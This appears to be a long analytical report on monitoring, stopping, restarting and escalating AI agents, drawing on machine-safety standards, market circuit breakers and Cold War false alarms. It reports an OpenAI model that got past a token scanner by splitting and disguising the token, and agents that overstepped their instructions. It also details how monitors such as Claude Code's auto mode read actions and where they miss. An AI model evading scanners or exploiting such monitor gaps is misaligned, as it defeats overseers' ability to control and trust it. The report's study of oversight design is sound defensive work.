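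A block also does less damage if it covers less. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard that blocks individual requests to the operating system, such as deleting one file, while the rest of the agent's command continues. The guard wrongly blocked at least one request in 3.4% of harmless commands, but the agent still completed 74.7% of its coding tasks, about the same as the 74.1% it completed without supervision. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a broader restriction that let agents read data but not change anything reduced their success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

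Even narrow blocks can hurt an agent's performance on its task. In an exploratory comparison of 32 matched pairs of runs, *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) found that a gate on one forbidden action reduced violations by 56 percentage points but also lowered the task score by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company can't assume its agents will recover as well as those in the more favourable studies.

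### Redirecting the agent

The security company Check Point argues that a monitor should usually guide an agent back to its task instead of shutting it down. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, the company says that an agent hijacked by an attacker needs an immediate automatic stop, but that a much more common problem is an agent pursuing a legitimate task too stubbornly. Check Point's method compares each planned action with the original task, blocks the action if it is dangerous, and tries to offer a safe way to continue.

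Check Point reports that in its own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as without safeguards. ETN gives no figures and names no paper, so readers can't tell from its account how many tasks the company tried or what "almost" means. ETN says Check Point ran the experiments in a research environment and did not test a commercial product.

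Check Point also has a financial interest in the result. Its *AI agent security just had its catalyst moment* promotes a product that checks agents' actions before they happen. At least one of the company's products works more simply than the experiment. IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a service for Amazon's customers that allows or denies an action, but does not mention suggesting an alternative.

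University researchers have published more detailed support for the idea. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks which data an agent uses in each action and checks the flow against written policies. If an action breaks a policy, the system gives the agent feedback that points it towards a safe alternative. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without any defence. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) likewise found that a guard that could ask an agent to revise its plan balanced safety and useful work better than guards that mainly blocked.

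Other results suggest that the benefit is sometimes negligible. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents completed 70.2% of tasks with no guard, 70.8% with a check before each action, and 71.3% when the check also suggested a remedy. Blocking had barely affected task completion, so there was little lost performance for a suggestion to recover. *LEANGUARD* found no clear safety benefit from explaining a block to the agent. A separate AI judge flagged 6.5% of episodes with an explanation and 5.6% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

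Feedback can also help an attacker, because an explanation of why an action failed reveals what the monitor checks. Check Point's distinction between hijacked and stubborn agents would avoid this problem if a monitor could reliably tell them apart, but both may begin with the same forbidden action. Limiting retries reduces the risk. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) gives an agent corrective feedback for a set number of attempts, then blocks the action permanently and sends a person the full history.

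Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) reports that another vendor, Airlock Digital, goes further and claims that a bare refusal can make an agent's behavior riskier. The claim is marketing, but OpenAI has described a model that responded to a block by looking for a way around it.

### OpenAI's session monitor

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. In one session, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the complete token never appeared in one place.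 The model told the user this was a way to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session. Each step in the token case might have looked acceptable by itself, but the steps together showed what the model was doing. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and can resume the session if the alarm was false. A pause is suitable here because the evidence builds up gradually and a long session may contain days of useful work.

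To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that all the misses were of low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It timed out before it could run and did no damage, but a rating based on what it could have done might well have been higher.

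OpenAI did not publish the number of replayed cases, the share of unwanted actions the monitor caught, or a false-alarm rate. A test on past misbehavior also provides little evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. OpenAI developed its safeguards in response to incidents like those it replayed, so they may work less well on new kinds of misbehavior. The model did not always repeat its earlier actions during a replay, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the safeguards.

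OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is encouraging, although staff may not notice a circumvention that the monitor misses. OpenAI also describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so some users must have had them. The length of each delay depends on how soon the user responds, and a false alarm at midnight could hold up a session until morning.

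### How to stop a machine

The highest steps of the ladder stop an agent altogether, and the way the monitor does this affects how much damage it causes. Machine designers use three *stop categories*, which the international standard IEC 60204-1 defines:

- A category 0 stop cuts power to the machine's motors immediately.
- A category 1 stop slows the machine under control and cuts the power once it has stopped.
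- A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on.

The category numbers indicate how a machine is stopped, not how urgent the stop is. Cutting the power isn't always the fastest method. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time without power, while a powered brake could stop it in seconds. A category 2 stop makes restarting easy, but a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again. The standard therefore requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1.

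For the company's agents, a category 0 stop would kill the agent's program and revoke its credentials at once, even if the agent was partway through changing an order. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a hard stop like this, which ends the agent's network connections, shuts down the software containers it runs in, and revokes its access and encryption keys. A category 1 stop would complete or undo the current change before revoking access. A paused session resembles category 2, because the agent keeps its credentials and can continue immediately. But pausing doesn't stop an attacker who has copied those credentials from using them.

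A category 1 stop is usually the best choice for an agent that has made an honest mistake. If an attacker may control the agent, the orderly part should be short, and separate software should carry it out. Otherwise the attacker could use the extra seconds to finish the theft.

A stopped agent may also start again, since many companies use software that automatically restarts failed programs. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that CrowdStrike's kill switch stops an agent, prevents it from relaunching on the chosen computers, and bars it from the company network. A human administrator has to trigger the switch.

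### When traders can see the halt coming

Anyone who knows when a stop will happen can change their behavior before it does. Stock markets are the best-studied example, because exchanges publish the price falls that will halt trading. A halt is meant to give traders time to think and find buyers. But a trader who expects trading to halt in ten minutes has a reason to sell now, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

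On 1 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule for halting stock trading. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% soon after lunch, and the loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, the first halt came about 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second roughly two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

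The regulator said that the rule had made the falls worse through a magnet effect but had not been their main cause. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. But the two triggers were so close together that, after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock traders in until the next day, which made it risky to wait for calm.

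US exchanges had a different problem on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening. The exchanges pause trading in a single stock or fund for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a moving band and stays there for 15 seconds. That day they paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the many shares they hold. Because some of those shares were not trading normally, dealers could not tell what the funds were worth, and many stopped offering to buy them. Some funds reopened at poor prices and then reached an edge of the band again as they recovered.

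Later changes dealt mainly with how trading restarts. Since 2016, if a stock has no opening trade, the exchanges have based its first band on the previous day's close instead of on opening quotes that might be far from a sensible price. By the end of 2017, other exchanges had to wait for a stock's main exchange to reopen it. If that exchange can't match buyers and sellers within an allowed range, it extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range.

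Research on the magnet effect is divided. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in the *Journal of Finance* in 1994, with a model in which traders bring their trades forward and so make a halt more likely. Goldstein and Kavajecz found signs of this on the New York Stock Exchange on 27 October 1997, when traders hurried to act before the second halt of the day. In a 2003 study of daily price limits in Taiwan, Cho and colleagues found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower one.

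In 2007, Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange. A stock that reached its limit there went into a short auction, so traders could still place orders and had less reason to rush. In March 2020, the US market fell 7% on four days, which stopped trading for 15 minutes each time, but it never reached the next trigger at 13%. The wider gap may have helped, although nobody can know how those days would have gone without it.

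Evidence from markets suggests spacing the steps of a ladder far enough apart for the milder one to take effect before the next. It also suggests that a stop causes less of a rush if people can still do some business during it. An AI agent that knows a trigger may try to avoid setting it off, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised the token, instead of racing towards it. A company can hide its exact thresholds from its agents, but an agent that keeps trying may still work them out from what the monitor blocks.

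### Who restarts the system, and on what evidence

Rules for stopping a system often include little about restarting it. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments of AI governance and found none that fully explains when a stopped system may resume. Machine-safety standards include one clearer rule, that resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine. A person resets the stop and then gives a separate start command, so releasing a button can't start a blade while someone is near it.

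Restarting after a larger stop should require stricter approval. The company could let its software release a held refund when the second check clears it, and let the employee in charge of a session resume it after a pause. Restarting an agent or the fleet should require someone who isn't under pressure to finish that agent's work. If that person needs written instructions to restart the system, the company has to keep those instructions somewhere accessible during a stop. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns against storing emergency procedures on systems that depend on the agents that have failed.

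The evidence for restarting should address the reason for the stop. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after someone demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez reports that access returned in stages, with the last stage on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the demonstrated method. The filter was relevant evidence, though it couldn't rule out other ways around the safeguards.

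A halted fleet has no sessions to flag, so a lack of alarms doesn't show that the fault has been fixed. A rule that restarted the agents after an hour without alarms would restart them after every halt, and if the fault remained, the monitor would halt them again. The company needs to find the cause, correct it, and replay the sessions that led to the stop.

The company should then restore the system in an order that prevents new harm. The monitor has to be working before any agent restarts. Staff should cancel outdated scheduled tasks and compare unfinished orders with the payment records, because an agent that repeats its last step might pay the same refund twice. The company can let the agents read accounts first, then change orders, and finally issue refunds.

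Restarting a few agents first provides more evidence. Suppose 25 agents, which together handle about 21 sessions an hour, return to work and people check every session. If the fault is still there and makes one session in ten harmful, the company has a 95% chance of seeing it within 29 sessions, or about 85 minutes. If the fault affects only one session in 1,000, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 sessions, or six days. A trial restart is a good test for common faults, but for rare ones the company has to rely mainly on understanding the cause.

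The company can prevent repeated stops and starts by using a lower threshold for restarting than for stopping. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so small changes around 20 have no effect. If the company halts its agents at 25 alarms an hour, it might expand the trial only when the alarm rate, scaled up to the whole fleet, has stayed below five an hour.

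It should also limit automatic restart attempts, because each one can repeat the disturbance, as happened with the failed power line in July 2024. Many devices that reconnect power lines stop after three or four tries and wait for a person. The company might allow its software to restart an agent once, wait longer before a second attempt, and require a person's approval for a third.

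## When the monitor must ask a person

*Escalation* means handing a decision to a person, along with the evidence and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. The company with 500 agents already requires a person's approval to stop more than 25 agents in an hour or to restart an agent for the third time. Escalation helps only if the person can make a better decision than the monitor and make it in time.

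### Approval, veto and report

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) summarises three of the ways that research on automation describes for dividing a decision between a person and a system. The system can suggest an action, act unless a person vetoes it, or act and then inform the person.

Suppose the company's monitor has grounds to halt an agent. Under an approval rule, it sends a request, and the agent keeps running until someone approves. Under a veto rule, it sends a warning and halts the agent ten minutes later unless someone objects. Under a report rule, it halts the agent at once and notifies someone who can reverse the decision.

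Approval works only if a person can answer before the harm happens. The Air Force's ground-collision system can't wait for approval, so it acts first and lets the pilot override it. A veto also takes time, because someone has to notice the announcement and look at the evidence. Ten seconds is too short for that, so a veto rule with a ten-second countdown is in practice a report rule.

Whether the monitor should ask a person first also depends on what people can undo. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger checks on an agent when the stakes are high, when its actions are irreversible, or when it has extensive tools and memory. It classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. The monitor has reason to act early to prevent irreversible harm, but also has reason to ask first if people could not undo its intervention. If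 both the harm and the intervention are irreversible, the monitor needs a reversible step, such as holding a payment while a person decides.

The person asked must know something that the monitor doesn't, or be able to find it out. An employee might know that a customer phoned that morning to arrange an unusually large refund, or that hundreds of order changes come from a planned price correction. A reviewer who sees only the text that the monitor read may repeat its mistake after a delay of several minutes.

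The company's monitor could therefore block actions and pause sessions without asking first, then report them afterwards, since staff can easily reverse both. A veto rule would suit halting one agent, because that delays less than one session an hour. Halting the whole fleet should need a person's approval, because a needless halt costs $500,000. The law may also require human oversight, although Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the EU's oversight rules ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

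### Thirteen hours of review a day

If a person spent 15 minutes on each of the monitor's 52 daily alarms, the reviews would take 13 hours a day. Only 1.8 of those alarms are real, so the reviewer would find a harmful session about once every seven hours of review. Someone who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 96.5% of the time.

Alarms also queue for review. If they arrive at random around the clock and one reviewer is always on duty, the average alarm waits about nine minutes before the reviewer opens it and is answered after about 24 minutes. Covering every hour of the week takes four or five employees. If all 52 alarms came during an eight-hour working day, one reviewer could clear only 32 of them, and 20 would be left over each evening.

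The automated second check described earlier reduces the load to about four alarms a day, or one hour of review. A reviewer on duty could open most of these immediately, and 39% of them would be real. But the second check also discards a real alarm every five or six days without any person seeing it.

These averages don't cover a mass alarm. If a bad update made the monitor flag all 500 agents, separate 15-minute reviews would take 125 hours. The company should combine alarms that seem to have the same cause into one request and attach a few sessions for the reviewer to inspect. The answer then affects hundreds of agents, so the reviewer should spend more than 15 minutes on it if the danger allows the delay.

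### When nobody answers

The person may be asleep, in a meeting or dealing with another alarm, so every escalation rule needs a default for when nobody answers. If the rule doesn't state one, the default follows from its other terms. For example, if the rule only says that the monitor needs approval to intervene, the suspicious action goes ahead when nobody answers. The company can choose from three safer defaults.

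| Default | What the monitor does | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps one action waiting while the session continues | One refund is late | The agent may do the same harm by another route |
| Pause | Stops the session at a point from which it can resume | One customer waits for an answer | The agent's other sessions continue |
| Act | Carries out the proposed intervention, such as halting the agent | About seven sessions wait during an eight-hour night | The harm stops, apart from anything already sent |

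Holding an action is a good default when the second check hasn't confirmed the alarm, because a needless hold does little harm. The held action must not go through automatically when time runs out. If a refund went through after an hour without a reply, a fraudster could request one at 3 a.m., when nobody was likely to answer. But holding can be the wrong default where delay is dangerous, as it might be for a hospital's medicine order.

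Pausing is better once the second check confirms the alarm. About 39% of confirmed alarms are real, and each justified pause saves $20,000, so the company gains from pausing overnight unless a needless pause costs more than about $13,000. For an unconfirmed alarm, that limit is only about $720, so the default should be milder than a pause.

Acting is the right default when waiting quickly becomes more expensive than a needless stop. In the earlier example of a mass alarm, a needless halt costs $1,000 per agent, and each hour of waiting costs about $16,700 per agent if the alarm is real. If p is the chance that it is real, waiting for a correct answer is worthwhile only if the answer comes within

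3.6 × (1 − p) / p minutes.

That is 32 minutes if 10% of mass alarms are real, and just under four minutes if half are. If nobody answers in that time, there may be nobody at the desk, so waiting longer makes even less sense.

Letting the monitor halt the fleet whenever nobody answers conflicts with the limit of 25 agents an hour. The limit would then only delay a faulty monitor, and at night there might be nobody to stop it. As a compromise, the monitor could take the strongest action within its own limits, such as holding every refund and every transfer of customer data, while it contacts the next person on the list.

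Silence can also count as evidence. The railway rules of 1898 required drivers to treat it as a sign of danger, and the Soviet Union applied the same idea far more drastically in the 1980s. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after a nuclear attack that had cut off the country's leaders. Its conditions included loss of contact with the leaders and nuclear explosions. If the conditions were met, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. Much about Perimeter is still secret, but on this account loss of contact did not trigger a launch by itself. The decision passed to the officers, and only if there was separate evidence of an attack.

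### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used to ask users to approve many commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this with an automated check that reviews each action and blocks dangerous ones. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

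The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's performance stayed the same. People who approve everything quickly will see more requests, so they may account for some of the decline.

Using the testers and the check together would have caught 943 commands instead of 937, because the testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the same commands tended to get past both. Asking a person to read the same text was a weak second check, as expected from the earlier example of a misleading summary.

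In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans are larger decisions that come up less often, and the user knows what the project needs. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that users pay more attention when asked about something they can judge.

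People also turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Sanko and Tian studied 1.53 million *skills*, reusable instruction files that agents load for particular tasks. They estimate that about one in 17 contains a line that loosens human oversight, such as telling the agent to proceed without asking. The estimate is rough because about 30% of the lines their software flagged were wrongly flagged, and it missed about 39% of the real ones. Still, if an approval step exists only as an instruction, one popular skill can remove it from the many agents that copy the file.

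### How far the study applies

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a new default setting. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake could not damage their own projects. They also lacked the knowledge people have of their own work, and that knowledge is one of the main reasons to ask a person. Developers might do better on code they care about, but the 97% approval rate gives little reason to expect them to examine every command.

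The study also measured only missed dangers, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Gusto, a company that uses the automated check, found that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures support the experiment's findings, but an AI model graded the sessions, and users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

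The testers decided whether an agent could act, while the company's reviewers would decide whether a monitor could stop one. A tester who always clicks "yes" lets dangerous commands through, but a reviewer who does so allows needless stops. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may instead get used to clicking "no" and dismiss the real ones too. The company can't assume that its reviewers would catch 13.6% of real dangers, or any other share, until it has tested them on its own alarms.

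### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The best-known argument for keeping people in charge comes from the Cold War, when officers rejected several false warnings of nuclear attack. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, analysed satellite and radar data and sent the results to other command posts.

On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US west coast detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a declassified White House memo, Odom (1979) recalls wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The rules called for a conference with the defence secretary and other top officials, but the duty officer didn't start one because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

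A more alarming warning came on 9 November, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, though many accounts say that someone had loaded the wrong tape. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the display had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but that the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites had detected no launches either. Officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the warning false in less than six.

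At least ten fighters had already taken off as a precaution, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Forden wrote in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that missile crews had received a preliminary warning of attack.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes another display error. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines while staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch.

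Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was randomly replacing zeros with twos in outgoing messages.

Engineers then added software to catch the error. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the software didn't work when the fault returned on 6 June. The bomber crews started their engines again, and officers again recognised the warning as false.

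### Petrov's decision in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the monitoring bunker, decided that the warning was false and didn't pass it to his superiors.

Petrov had been told to expect a massive first strike, but the system showed only five missiles. Forden quotes him as explaining that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar would have detected real missiles only some minutes later, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence of a false alarm at first and became stronger as time passed.

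Petrov's reasoning assumed that the United States would attack with many missiles at once. It would have failed if the Americans had launched a small strike, or if sunlight had caused false reports of hundreds of launches. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles in response to that many false reports. Petrov's reasoning is known largely from interviews he gave later.

### What the officers knew

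In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the most important evidence came from other machines. Officers could compare NORAD's analysis with satellite and radar readings, some of which reached the command posts directly. Software could have made the same comparison, just as the revised MCAS compares two sensors. These cases therefore support using independent measurements at least as strongly as they support relying on human judgement.

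People contributed more when nobody had planned for the fault. No rule required the officers on 3 June to check whether the missile counts at different command posts matched, but they could see that the numbers made no sense. Petrov used knowledge about war that his warning system didn't contain. A designer can turn such observations into automatic checks after an incident, but someone has to make them first.

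The officers also worked under better conditions than Anthropic's testers. From January 1979 to June 1980, the US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, about seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats, about two a week. Trained staff at several sites examined each possible threat together. Only four warnings led to a higher-level threat assessment, which brought in more senior officers, and none reached the final level, which would have included the president. Anthropic's testers could face 50 requests in one session, and each tester decided alone.

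But all these warnings were false, so the record can't show how well the officers would have recognised a real attack. Someone who dismissed every alarm would have been right each time. Anthropic's study has the opposite gap, since it measured missed dangers but not false alarms. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began while they were sorting out bad data, and found no clear answer. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

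Observers also disagree about how dangerous the June alerts were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the alerts had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had prevented any irrevocable action. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, later testified that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The National Security Archive summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The officers may have succeeded partly because conditions were calm.

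### What an escalation message should contain

On 3 October 1979, Odom kept hearing that NORAD had high confidence in its system, but he needed to know that only one radar had detected the missile. He pointed out that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but the president would have had the same uncertain data. An escalation message should therefore include the evidence behind the alarm and list which independent sources agree, which disagree and which haven't reported yet. It should also distinguish a working sensor that detects nothing from one that is switched off.

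The company's monitor might send a message like this:

> Agent 212 is trying to refund $4,800 to a bank account that someone added to the customer's profile nine minutes ago. The refund is on hold, but the rest of the session is still running. The payment records show no matching order, but the customer's login history looks normal. About 39 in 100 alarms of this kind are real. You can release the refund, refuse it, or pause the session. If nobody answers by 14:40, the refund will stay on hold and this request will go to the duty manager.

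The reviewer can check the payment records without relying on the agent's account of the refund. The message also includes evidence against the alarm, because listing only suspicious facts would bias the reviewer towards confirming it. The 39% figure discourages both automatic approval and automatic dismissal, but the company has to update it as results come in. The reviewer can also see how long the decision can wait and what will happen by default if they miss the deadline.

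A real warning should also look different from a routine message. NORAD used to test its lines by constantly sending messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, so one faulty chip could turn a test into an apparent attack. It later gave the test messages a separate format and added a display of what it was sending, because its own staff had been unable to see the false warnings. The company should likewise keep a copy of each message where someone other than the recipient can check it.

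The monitor also needs a way to withdraw a warning and stop any action the warning has triggered. On 3 June 1980, a Pacific Command aircraft took off as part of the standard response to a threat assessment, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. If the company's monitor cancels an alarm, it should notify everyone who received the request and cancel any halt whose deadline has not passed.

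## Language models as monitors of AI agents

The monitor of an AI agent is often another language model. It reads a record of the agent's work and a set of written rules, then outputs a decision on whether the agent may take its next action. Anyone can write these rules in plain English, but there is no way to calculate beforehand how the model will apply them.

### How written rules become a verdict

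Software gives a language-model monitor one long text containing the rules, the record so far and the proposed action. The model continues the text with either a one-word verdict or some reasoning that ends in a verdict. An engineer can set a pressure controller to close a valve at 48 bar, but a language-model monitor has no comparable setting. To make it stricter, a designer rewrites the rules, perhaps by telling it to block when in doubt, and then has to measure what changed.

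Different models can also apply different thresholds when given the same instructions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models that relied only on written instructions to decide which operations to approve. One treated "please execute this" as sufficient authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation. The other two asked for confirmation even for some legitimate ones. Replacing the model behind a monitor may therefore change which operations it approves, even if the instructions stay the same.

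A language model can work properly and still misjudge an action because the text it receives lacks a crucial fact, whereas a sensor's errors usually come from a fault in the sensor. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, which could be only files that the computer can regenerate in one project but the source code in another. A monitor that reads only the command cannot distinguish these cases, however well it reasons.

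The monitor may also make the same errors as the agent it watches. Two models from the same developer have probably learned from similar text and may misread an instruction in the same way. None of the tests described below isolates this effect, so its size is unknown.

### What Claude Code's monitor reads

Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, is an unusually well-documented example. Anthropic launched it in March 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

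Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that ordinary software first lets through actions with little potential for harm. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project, where the user can review changes through version control. Everything else goes to the monitor, including web requests, changes outside the project and most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

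The monitor, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Software removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the monitor to accept a bad action, and the output of the agent's commands, which may contain text from an attacker. When Anthropic left both in, the monitor became worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the monitor missed the fewest such cases but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

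Without the missing text, the monitor can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel a job found the job's name in a list or made it up. A similar problem arises when an agent hands part of its task to a second agent. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's messages, so whatever the first agent asks for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions at the handover and reviews the second agent's actions when it reports back.

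Giving a monitor selected facts can reduce the number of attacks it misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded by giving the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic did not report the effect on false alarms.

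### Denials, exceptions and the user's wishes

Anthropic's configuration guide gives the order in which the monitor applies its rules:

1. An absolute denial blocks an action even if the user wants it. The built-in one covers sending private data outside the user's environment.
2. A soft denial blocks other risky actions, such as releasing software to customers, unless an exception or an explicit request permits them.
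3. An exception permits a routine case that a soft denial would otherwise block, such as installing a package that the project already lists.
4. An explicit request from the user overrides any soft denial that remains.

A request authorises an action only if it describes the action itself. An agent asked to "clean up the repo" is not authorised to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, without a specific request such as "force-push this branch".

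These rules are all written in prose, so even an absolute denial works only if the model recognises that it applies. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends the software-enforced denials mentioned earlier. These denials also stop a developer from weakening a company's rules, since a developer's personal exception can override the company's soft denials.

Software rules can miss a command that is written slightly differently, because they match text literally. A user can require Claude Code to ask before running any command that begins with "git push", but the rule does not apply if the agent puts an option between the two words. A language model would probably recognise both versions as the same action.

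If the monitor returns no usable verdict, Claude Code fails safe and blocks the action.

### Two stages and their error rates

Claude Code's monitor checks each action in up to two stages. In the first, the model is told to lean towards blocking and answers with a single word. If it flags the action, it reads the same text again and is told to reason carefully. Claude Code blocks the action only if both stages say to block, which is a form of two-out-of-two voting.

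Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on real overstepping | Misses on artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
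| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through roughly one in nine of the overstepping actions the first stage caught. Rereading the same text helps a lot here, though an earlier example suggested it adds little. The likely reason is that many first-stage errors came from a hasty answer with a bias towards blocking. More reasoning can correct those errors but can't supply facts missing from the text.

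The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to overwriting the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

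### Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session

After a block, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way instead of working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns control to the user. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the session instead.

The rule keeps most false alarms from becoming drastic interventions. In a harmless session with 100 reviewed actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action gives a 33% chance of at least one needless block. If every block ended the session, about a third of such sessions would fail. Under the rule, the agent normally loses only the blocked attempt and continues working.

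False alarms can share a cause, so three can occur in a row, which would almost never happen if they were independent. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, repeated blocks on the same destination usually mean that the monitor lacks context, for instance because nobody has listed a company server as trusted. An agent that needs that server may reach the limit within minutes. This is a minor problem if the user is at the keyboard, but an unattended job would end.

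The limit of twenty has a different problem, which is that it stays the same however long the session is. A harmless session with 5,000 reviewed actions would have about 20 false alarms on average, so it would reach the limit about half the time. For very long sessions, a limit on the rate of blocks would make more sense than a limit on the total.

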